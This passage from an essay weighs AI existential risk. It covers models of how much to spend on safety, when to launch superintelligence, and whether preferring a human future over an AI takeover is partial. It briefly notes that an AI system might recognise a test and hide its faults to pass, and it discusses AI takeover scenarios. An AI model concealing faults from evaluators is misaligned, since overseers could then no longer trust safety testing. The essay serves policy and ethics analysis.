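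| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, per cent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 per cent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 per cent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth 5 million dollars | 8.3 |
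| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the recommended amount, as in the 12.5 per cent case, because the work is finished sooner. But by Jones's approximation, the recommended amount falls to zero if safety work is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the initial risk is only 0.1 per cent.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, and the removable share of it ranged from none to all. The average recommendation was 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. The recommendation was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in a third. Counting one future generation the size of the present population raised the average to 18.4 per cent. One per cent of American GDP is more than 310 billion dollars a year, according to Gilson (2026),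 who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones said in the interview that he could not name the right figure but that it was far above current spending.

### A mismatch of units

These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline he describes in his slides for a 2025 conference, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. At 10 million dollars a life, that cut is worth 25,000 dollars to each American but costs each of them 85,000. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about 134,000 dollars a head and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 33,000.

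The problem seems to be that the model measures income per decade but the value of a life in years of consumption. A typical person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so the formula should use 12 decades, but it uses 120. This makes safety spending look ten times as valuable as it should. With matching units, optimal spending is zero in the baseline and, by a rough calculation, in most of the simulations.

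Spending is still justified if the risk is higher, the spending is more effective, or people have some concern for later generations. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. At 5 per cent, with matching units and the other baseline assumptions, optimal spending in the model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. If the risk stays at 1 per cent but one future generation also counts, optimal spending is a few per cent of GDP.

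### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They consider AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that would kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates of these risks over the next century, and assuming the danger is the same in every decade, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

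They then list precautions that the American government could take for less than 400 billion dollars over the decade. Most of the money would go to pandemic defences such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water. AI safety and governance would get at most 10 billion. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value it as follows:

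1. A catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At 7 million dollars each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
4. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, the benefit is worth 646 billion.

About 80 per cent of this benefit, or 517 billion dollars, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes the test even if nobody else counts. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

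The package costs about 1,200 dollars per person and gives the average American a benefit worth about 1,960 dollars, but some people would lose. An 80-year-old has little to gain from preventing a catastrophe ten years from now, and someone on a low income would pay less for safety than the assumed 7 million dollars per statistical life. Taxes that rise with income help with the differences in income but not with those in age.

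As in Jones's model, the recommended spending depends almost entirely on how much risk each dollar removes. The table compares three assumptions about this, valuing each American life at $10 million and ignoring discounting.

| Source of the assumption | Cut in each person's risk of death per billion dollars | Value to 340 million Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 1 in 12 million | 0.27 billion dollars |
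| Shulman and Thornley's cautious case | 1 in 720,000 | 4.7 billion dollars |
| Greaves and MacAskill's cautious case | 1 in 100,000 | 34 billion dollars |

Americans break even if a billion dollars cuts the risk by about 1 in 3.4 million. None of the three assumptions is based on measurement. Shulman and Thornley defend their assumption by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds that, as far as we can tell, are like ours, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That is plausible for the whole package, since it covers three dangers, but it is weak evidence of what the AI research alone would achieve. The first billion may also achieve far more than the hundredth, so a case for spending 10 billion does not justify spending 310 billion a year.

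It is also unclear what the larger sums would buy. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. If safety requires slower progress, the largest downside may be the delay to AI's benefits, which research budgets don't include.

Chevalier tests the method on asteroids, which could also wipe out a country or a species. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the chance of losing its population to an asteroid over ten years by about 1 in 83,000. That implies a value of $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark. Perhaps people mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries leave the work to one another. Either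 of these last two would explain the low spending without showing that it was in Americans' interest.

### Where longtermism would spend more

A policy based on the value of future lives would keep spending beyond the point where it benefits present people. If Jones's model counted 10^14 future people, the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, it would recommend spending more than 80 per cent of GDP a year, even with the units corrected. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy would accept such demands. They imagine a government paying scientists high salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or keeping colonies of trained people isolated underground. To pay for this, it would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks.

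They identify three areas in which longtermism would ask for more than cost-benefit analysis does:

- refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild, which would save hardly anyone now alive;
- precautions against AI disasters and pandemics that cost more than they are worth to present people;
- a shift of money away from preventing nuclear war, which could kill billions but would probably leave survivors.

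Shulman and Thornley nonetheless argue that the cheaper policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best precautions pass the ordinary test anyway and each further precaution reduces the risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of escape and lower the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the chance that an escaped pathogen ends civilisation, safer laboratories would lower the total by only a quarter of a point.

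A longtermist could accept all this and still want the remaining precautions, because cutting the risk by even another 0.01 percentage points would save an expected 10 billion lives if 10^14 people are still to come. Shulman and Thornley give longtermists a better reason than diminishing returns to settle for less: a compromise most citizens can accept would do far more for the future than a demand they reject. They would also let governments count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would each give $5 a year for refuges, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

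### A gift worth one cent

Even if a large safety budget is in the doctor's interest, a donation from her own pocket is not. Suppose, using invented figures, that a billion dollars of research lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that every dollar is equally effective, and that each of the world's eight billion people values their own life at 10 million dollars. A gift of 1,000 dollars then lowers the risk by one in a billion. That reduction is worth one cent to the doctor (10 million dollars divided by a billion) and 80 million dollars to all eight billion people together.

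She would therefore lose 999.99 dollars by making a gift that does 80,000 times as much good as it costs. Even if she valued her daughter's life at a hundred times her own, the gift would be worth only one dollar more to her. Wealth doesn't help much either. A billionaire who would pay 10 billion dollars to save his own life would get back only 10 dollars' worth of safety for every 1,000 he gave. The doctor would break even only if 1,000 dollars lowered the risk by 1 in 10,000, and at that rate anyone with 100,000 dollars could eliminate a 1 per cent risk.

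A tax changes the result because everyone pays at once. If eight billion people shared the cost of the billion-dollar programme equally, each would pay 12.5 cents and receive a cut in risk worth 10,000 dollars. The doctor's own 12.5 cents would still buy her almost nothing, since nearly all her benefit would come from other people's payments. If she could exempt herself without affecting theirs, it would be in her self-interest to do so. The tax is in her self-interest only because the choice is between everyone paying and nobody paying.

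Self-interest also gives her little reason to campaign for the tax. Shulman and Thornley observe that although many people would benefit from a safer world, it is in hardly anyone's interest to work for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. They expect longtermists to do it, since longtermists are willing to make sacrifices for others. On this account, people with wider concerns may be needed to bring about even a policy that self-interest fully justifies.

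Countries and companies have the same problem on a larger scale. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a precaution that cost a trillion dollars and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the proceeds on safety research.

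In the invented example, the gift is easy to justify for someone who gives equal weight to everyone now alive, because it saves an expected eight lives, far more than the same money would save through bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, bednets would save more lives in expectation, so the doctor needs evidence about what the research achieves before she can decide where to give out of concern for existing people. No plausible evidence would justify the gift on self-interested grounds.

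### Whether fear of extinction makes people care less

Jones assumes that a greater danger gives people more reason to act, but Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that it may give them less. People who think they might not live to enjoy a later benefit have a reason to prefer a smaller one now. Believing that humanity might die out gives them the same reason to be impatient, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that this will make them less willing to invest in the long term, including in preventing extinction.

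In their model, a person has a constant chance m of dying from ordinary causes in each period, and humanity has a constant chance M of dying out. There is no other reason to discount the future. For a selfish person, a benefit t periods away has a weight of

(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t.

Suppose that m is 1 per cent a year. To a selfish person, who does not care which of the two risks kills them, a benefit thirty years from now has a weight of 74 per cent if M is zero and 55 per cent if M is also 1 per cent. Someone who cares equally about every member of a family of constant size can ignore m, because children replace the people who die, but cannot ignore M, because extinction would end the family. If M rises from zero to 1 per cent, the weight of the same benefit to the family falls from 100 to 74 per cent. Growiec and Prettner find this effect even for a planner who adds up the welfare of all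 humanity.

They allow one exception. People who believe that a particular precaution will work can approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time, so they need not become more impatient. This exception is broad, because the model includes only weights for benefits at different dates and no choice about prevention, while safety spending is attractive because it changes those weights. In Jones's model, where people can pay to lower the risk, doubling the initial risk raises the recommended spending.

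The paradox does apply to dangers that nobody can reduce. If the doctor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years whatever anyone does, her pension and a programme to deflect asteroids in the 2060s are each worth a fifth less to her. Research that could lower that risk would lose none of its value. She would lose interest in it only if she believed it could not succeed, and then she would have no reason to pay for it even if she were perfectly patient.

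## When to build superintelligence: existing people's interests and the long-run future

Jones's spending model assumes that someone will build advanced AI. How soon they should build superintelligence is a harder question for anyone who cares about both existing people and the long-run future. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, which is good for everyone. But some existing people will die during the wait, while later generations lose very little if their future starts a few decades late.

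Nick Bostrom has written about this question from the point of view of existing people and from that of the long-run future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted every possible future life and concluded that safety should come before speed. Each year of delay in settling other stars means that vast numbers of people who could have lived that year do not. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a decade's delay wastes only a tiny part of what they offer, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

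Bostrom's 2026 working paper on timing counts only people who already exist, and they cannot wait indefinitely. He rejects comparing the launch of superintelligence to Russian roulette, since someone who declines to play is safe. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her, but the disease will kill her without it, and if she waits for a better surgeon she may die first.

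### The 97 per cent rule

Let P be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Bostrom assumes that without it, the average person would live another 40 years. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

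If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever P is below 97 per cent. The limit depends on how much life there is to gain. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, P would have to be below 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, they would count as 120, and the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

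These figures are averages, so they don't show who gains. Suppose only one person in ten got the new medicine and everyone else still had 40 years. The average after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any P below 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. The rule also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, because it gives every year of life a positive value.

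### The best date for each concern

In practice people can also launch later, when the risk is lower. The following example uses invented figures for the risk. P starts at 50 per cent and safety work lowers it continuously at a rate of 10 per cent a year, so after t years

P = 0.5 × e^(−0.1t).

For existing people, take Bostrom's figures of a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it. Waiting at a given moment has two benefits. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 0.1 × P a year, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1,400 years of life. People also live through the year of waiting itself. The cost is that one person in 40 dies during that year and loses a (1 − P) chance of another 1,400 years. The best moment to launch is when the benefits no longer exceed the cost:

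Setting 0.1P × 1,400 + 1 equal to (1/40) × (1 − P) × 1,400 gives 140P + 1 = 35 − 35P, so P = 34/175, or about 19.4 per cent.

P falls to that level after 10 × ln(0.5/0.194), or about nine and a half years. The general formula in Bostrom's appendix gives the same answer. With p0 for the initial risk, r for the rate of safety progress, and m0 and m1 for mortality before and after the launch, the best delay is

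t = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)] = 10 × ln(0.0625/0.0243) = 9.5 years.

Now suppose that only humanity's survival counts, that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and that a successful launch would remove them. Humanity's chance of surviving is then e^(−0.001t) × (1 − P). A year of waiting adds 0.1P to that chance through safety work and subtracts 0.001 × (1 − P) through the other dangers. These effects balance when P falls to 1/101, or about 1 per cent, after 39 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* balances the same two risks. The example shows why its author expected selfish actors to accept more danger, since an individual's yearly risk of death is 25 times humanity's yearly risk from the other dangers.

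| Launch after | P at launch | Average years left for existing people | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 899 | 80% |
| 20 years | 7% | 807 | 91% |
| 39 years | 1% | 545 | 95% |

A 39-year delay, the best for the long-run future, would leave existing people worse off than an immediate launch with a 50 per cent risk of killing them all, because more than 60 per cent of them would die while they waited. A compromise of 20 years would harm them much less. Compared with the nine and a half years that would be best for them, it would reduce their life expectancy by a tenth and raise humanity's chance of surviving by 11 percentage points, while waiting 39 years would raise that chance by 15.

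The gap between the dates depends on the assumptions. If other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, the best date for humanity's survival would be 17 years away. The 39-year figure also assumes that safety work keeps removing a tenth of the remaining risk for four decades. If that work stopped reducing the risk after 20 years, waiting longer would help nobody.

Faster safety progress brings the two dates closer together. If r doubled to 20 per cent a year, perhaps because of higher safety spending, the best dates would be about 8 and 23 years away, a gap of 15 years instead of 30. Very slow progress also brings existing people's date forward. If safety work removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, they would do best to launch at once, with a 50 per cent risk, because they would die faster than the risk fell.

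### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom adds several complications to the model. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and applies his formulas to the same example.

| Assumption added | Best delay | P at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 years | 19% |
| Each year of life counts for 3 per cent less than the one before | 11.6 years | 16% |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 26% |
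| People dislike gambling with their lives | 8.5 years | 21% |

Discounting delays the launch because most of the benefit is centuries away, while the risk of dying in a failed launch is near. The better life would be after a successful launch, the earlier it is best to launch, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, it would still be best to wait about three and a half years, because people who die in a failed launch never get to enjoy it. When the improvement is this large, discounting instead hastens the launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for it.

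The last row uses an estimate from health economics. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom therefore uses a formula in which twice as much life is worth only about 1.7 times as much. This favours more caution, but in the example it lengthens the delay by less than two years.

The timing of safety progress matters more. Bostrom expects moderate progress until researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then very fast progress for some weeks or months while they study that system. Progress would stay fast for about another year, then slow as the easier problems ran out. On the mortality figures above, when P is 20 per cent, waiting another year benefits existing people only if it removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. When P is 5 per cent, it has to remove more than a third. Existing people would therefore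 want to pause during the fast stages and launch soon after them, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is why, in the model, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years.

Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would pause for much longer. At a P of 5 per cent, they would gain from waiting another year if that removed just 2 per cent of the remaining risk, so they would wait through most of the slow stage too.

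Developers can use test results to decide when to launch a superintelligent system, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows the system's initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. The system is tested each time safety work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the expected risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass would lower it to 24 per cent and a failure would raise it to 64. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. However, this works only if the tests reveal the system's faults, and a system that recognised a test and hid its faults would pass however dangerous it was.

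### The old, the young and the poor

The next table keeps the same falling risk but replaces the average existing person with people whose mortality rises with age. It assumes that a 35-year-old has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying within the year and that this chance doubles with every eight years of age, which is roughly realistic for a rich country. It also assumes that the daughter is five.

| Whose interests decide | Best delay | P at launch |
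|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old | 2.7 years | 38% |
| The average existing person, in Bostrom's model | 9.5 years | 19% |
| The 35-year-old doctor | 22 years | 6% |
| Her five-year-old daughter | 37.5 years | 1.2% |
| Humanity's survival alone | 39 years | 1% |

The daughter would choose almost the same date out of self-interest as out of impartial concern for the long-run future. She is very unlikely to die before the risk becomes very low, so she can wait until then. The conflict over timing is therefore largely between older and younger people now alive, and a parent who puts her child first will usually favor a date that also suits future generations.

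Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives makes little difference overall. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. These effects could roughly cancel out across a whole population without cancelling out for each person. If the doctor's parents have died, her family ties are all reasons to wait.

Poverty, like old age, favors an earlier launch. People who live badly now have less to lose and more to gain from a successful launch, and people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, would therefore launch sooner than someone who weighed everyone's benefits equally. This argument assumes that poor people would receive the benefits, but they have often had to wait years for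 new medicines. A poor person who expected to be left out would have no reason to accept the risk.

One could object that people over 70 have already had a full life, so they have a weaker claim to more years. Bostrom answers that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to reduce. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that another thousand years would be worth as much to them as reaching 70 is to a child.

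The age of the decision-makers also matters. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may have its own reasons for delay. In the example, if 35-year-olds always controlled the launch and each group considered only its own survival, they would wait until P was below 0.3 per cent, which would take 52 years. Self-interest would then delay the launch longer than concern for humanity's survival would.

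A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would reduce the disagreement. If it cut the average person's mortality to a tenth of its present level, the best launch date for existing people would move from 9.5 to 34 years away. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, but he does not estimate how likely it is. The case for an early launch depends heavily on the breakthrough being unlikely. Dangerous uses of AI short of superintelligence, such as new bioweapons, would have the opposite effect by making waiting deadlier.

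### Riches as the prize

Much of what people hope to get from AI is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. In his hypothetical example, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent and has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. On these figures, society should keep using AI as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption (10 per cent divided by 1 per cent). In the United States, a year of life is worth about 250,000 dollars and average consumption is about 40,000 dollars a year, so a year of life is now worth about six years' consumption.

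The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on what economists call risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

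In the first row, satisfaction grows without limit, with the logarithm of consumption, so a society would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. In the other rows, satisfaction has an upper limit, and even infinite wealth would be worth only a modest risk. If the danger were 2 per cent a year instead of 1, society should stop immediately in all three cases, because the ratio is already above five.

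Poorer people would accept more risk from AI. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. If using AI carried a risk of 2 per cent a year, the average American would refuse to use it at all, but she would want to use it for about five years and accept a total risk of about 10 per cent.

Medical gains are an exception to this caution. Extra years of life are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, as Jones puts it, so they do not lose value the way extra money does. By Bostrom's simple rule, doubling the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years would justify a P of up to 50 per cent, even for someone who had no use for more money. This is the main reason Bostrom's limits are so much higher than the 2 to 4 per cent in Jones's cautious cases. Jones's figures are more relevant to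 someone who doubts that superintelligence would greatly extend life.

The size of the future population makes no difference in Jones's simple model. With a larger population, more people would be lost through extinction, but more would also enjoy the riches, so the two effects cancel out. This follows from his assumption that there is no other way to get the riches. In *Astronomical Waste*, later generations can have nearly everything if humanity waits, so adding more of them strengthens the case for safety. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses for safety work. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

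### Killing 97 per cent so that 3 per cent can live

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. This invites an objection, because the simple rule would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 needed to pass. Almost everyone would find such a launch monstrous. Yet it is better in one respect than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, because about 240 million survivors could carry on human life. Someone who rejects the certain killing and cares at all about the future seems to have even more reason to reject the gamble.

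The objection also applies to the more careful models. In the example above, P is 19 per cent at the best date for existing people, and a launch then would kill about 1.6 billion people in expectation.

Bostrom replied in the online discussion of his paper that the 97 per cent rule shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lot may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the sums are the same. A lottery would also leave the survivors far better off than the victims, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. The point about equality is a good one, since everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. The appeal to letting technology advance is weaker, because a company that launched a system it believed had a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone would be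 exposing people to that risk, not merely allowing it to arise.

Another objection is that the model misrepresents existing people. Many of them want their children to outlive them and humanity to continue, and would say that this is part of what matters to them. A view that serves only existing people could still count what they want for others. The model counts only the length and quality of their own lives, so it leaves out nearly all the attachments that Scheffler describes. If the doctor would give up a tenth of her life expectancy for a better chance that humanity survived, a calculation based on her life expectancy alone gives the wrong date for building superintelligence, judged by what she wants.

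Bostrom replied that wishes about the world's survival belong in an analysis from the impersonal perspective, which he had planned but left for future work. He does not endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one group of delegates in a moral parliament. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies before combining them. He also argued that governments act more like people who hold the person-affecting stance than like impartial longtermists, since they spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations.

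Examining one view at a time is reasonable, but the results cannot simply be averaged. In the example, giving both concerns some weight might lead to a delay of around 20 years. The exact delay would depend on how one compared a year of an existing person's life with a percentage point of humanity's chance of surviving, and neither calculation provides that comparison.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for haste in a way that lets him deny recommending it. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which analysis they publish first, since policymakers may act on the one about existing people before the one about the long-run future appears. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000.

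Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many considerations it leaves out. But he also offers his slogan as a possible practical lesson, so Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is understandable.

Häggström's strongest complaint concerns consent, which the paper does not discuss. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery comparison strengthens his point, because a surgeon may operate on a patient who accepts the risk, but not on a healthy five-year-old for the sake of a great-grandmother who cannot wait. A launch affects everyone at once, so people cannot each have the date that suits them. A majority vote would not fully solve this, because older people could outvote the young, and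 children and future generations would have no vote.

### A slowdown of two years

Häggström also worried about the effect of Bostrom's paper on Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had ended an essay in January 2026 with the words "We have no time to lose". In September 2026, however, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate.

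If such coordination delayed superintelligence by two years, and safety work lowered P by 10 per cent a year as before, the effect on each concern would depend on the initial value of P.

| P without the delay | Change in existing people's average life expectancy | Change in humanity's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88 years more | 9 points higher |
| 5% | 51 years less | 0.7 points higher |
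| 0.5% | 65 years less | 0.1 points lower |

If P is above about 20 per cent, both concerns support the slowdown, so people who disagree about the value of future generations could still agree on it. If P is below about 1 per cent, both oppose it. They conflict only between those levels, a range that includes both median estimates, 5 and 10 per cent, from the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. For someone who accepts those estimates, whether to support even a short delay depends on whose interests count.

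Existing people would also disagree among themselves. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, an 80-year-old would do best with an immediate launch, but the doctor would want to wait about ten years. She could support a two-year slowdown out of self-interest, love for her daughter or concern for the long-run future.

Bostrom's argument about stages implies that a two-year delay would do more good after a system capable of becoming superintelligent existed than before. A company with a lead over its competitors could pause until they caught up, but Bostrom says that any lead is now only a few months. A longer pause would need agreement among companies or governments. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

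He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, and cheaper computing power might build up during the pause and make progress more sudden afterwards. A pause might also become permanent. That should worry longtermists as well as people hoping for longer lives, because never building superintelligence might deprive humanity of most of what it could achieve. In the example, waiting 39 years instead of 20 raises humanity's chance of surviving from 91 to 95 per cent. If a permanent ban were as bad as extinction, a 4 per cent chance that the extra 19 years would lead to one would cancel the gain.

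## Whether preferring a human future is itself partial

Someone who cares impartially about the long-run future need not insist that its inhabitants be human. In Greaves and MacAskill's largest population estimates, most of the inhabitants are conscious digital minds, and an AI takeover might leave a great many of those. If their lives could be as good as ours, the doctor's wish to keep the future human might also be a form of partiality, toward a species rather than a daughter.

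### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett made this charge in 2025 against longtermists who want to delay advanced AI so that researchers have time to make it safe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Longtermists care so much about existential risk because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value that the future could hold.
2. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would do that. An AI takeover might not, because the AI systems could go on to build a civilisation that spread across the galaxies.
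3. A takeover is therefore a comparable loss only if a civilisation run by AI would be worth much less than one run by humans.
4. An impartial person cannot assume that it would be worth less just because its members are not human. She needs evidence that they would lack experience or pursue worse aims, and advocates of delay rarely offer any.
5. So the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species.

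Barnett agrees that killing everyone now alive would be terrible. But existing people also stand to gain from AI medicine, so he thinks concern for them favours delay only when the risk is fairly high, a matter that depends on the best time to launch. He compares an AI takeover to the ordinary turnover of generations, in which everyone dies and strangers take over. Scheffler used the same turnover to show how much we depend on those strangers. Barnett likens people who value the species above its living members to nationalists who put the nation's survival above its inhabitants' welfare.

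He has a commercial interest in rapid AI progress. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI systems and hopes to automate the whole economy. This interest is a reason to check his premises carefully, though it does not make them false.

The last step is the weakest. Someone who believes on thin evidence that machines will never feel anything may be careless, but she is not favouring her own species, since she would treat a human body that felt nothing the same way. On Nagel's test, a reason is agent-relative if it refers back to the person who has it. "It would keep my species in charge" does, but "it would lead to lives full of friendship and joy" does not, even if those lives are human. To find out which reason moves her, the doctor could ask whether she would prefer a future of AI systems that loved one another to a future of humans who loved nobody.

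Valuing a species does not have to be partial either. Conservationists who want tigers to survive are not favoring their own species. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, as Frick holds, a visitor from another planet would also have a reason to preserve it. Barnett could still fairly object that this argument differs from the one about trillions of future lives.

### How much worse an AI future would have to be

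Let v be the value of a future run by AI as a fraction of the value of one run by humans. If a delay lowers the chance of a takeover by d, and the human future would contain N lives, the delay gains

d × (1 − v) × N.

The usual argument sets v near zero. In a discussion of his essay, Barnett estimated that 680 million existing people whom AI medicine might have saved would die during a ten-year pause, at about 68 million deaths a year. Suppose the pause lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point and there will be 10^14 future people, the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates.

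| Value of an AI future (human future = 1) | Expected gain from the pause, in lives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion |
| 0.25 | 750 billion |
| 0.9 | 100 billion |
| 0.999 | 1 billion |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −100 billion |

Even at 0.999, the gain exceeds the 680 million deaths. Barnett's third premise is therefore too strong, because the longtermist case works if an AI future would be even very slightly worse on average. But if an AI future would be even slightly better, the same calculation favours letting the takeover happen. Barnett thinks we have so little information that we should suspend judgement, and in that case we can't use the vast numbers to decide.

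### Experience and aims

One reason to put v below 1 is that AI systems may have no experiences, whereas we know that humans do. If there is a 70 per cent chance that AI systems have them too, and their lives would then be as good as ours, v is 0.7. Barnett replies that AI systems might be more conscious than humans, or might turn resources into well-being more efficiently. At a 70 per cent chance, their lives would have to be about 1.4 times as good as ours for v to reach 1, and nobody has evidence for or against a figure like that.

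If digital minds can have good lives, humans who stayed in charge would probably create them too, and most inhabitants of either future might be digital. The dispute would then be about who chooses what those minds are like. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in an essay on when unaligned AI (AI that is not trying to do what people want) would be morally valuable. He wrote that both sides can hope for a universe eventually full of AI systems whose lives matter.

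Christiano says people often confuse whether an AI system can suffer or flourish, and so deserves decent treatment, with whether its aims would be good to achieve. The second question matters much more for the long-run future. A conscious system could enjoy turning galaxies into paperclips, and it would create no other conscious beings if it didn't need them for the job. Some people expect AI to behave like our children, and imagine it spreading through space and making its own strange art. Christiano thinks it equally realistic to compare AI to a corporation, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space pursuing its own equivalent of profit.

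Barnett answers that future AI systems will not have random aims, since developers train them on human writing and sell them to human customers. His critics reply that our children share our genes and upbringing as well as our writing, so they are more likely to care about what we care about. The critics seem right that children are more likely to share our values, but not about how much more likely. An AI takeover would also be some evidence that the training had gone wrong. The resulting civilisation could even be worse than no civilisation at all. If it was indifferent to suffering, it might create huge numbers of workers that suffered, should pain turn out to be an efficient way to control them. Humans have done something similar to farm animals, so human control would not rule this out either.

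### What waiting is worth under ignorance

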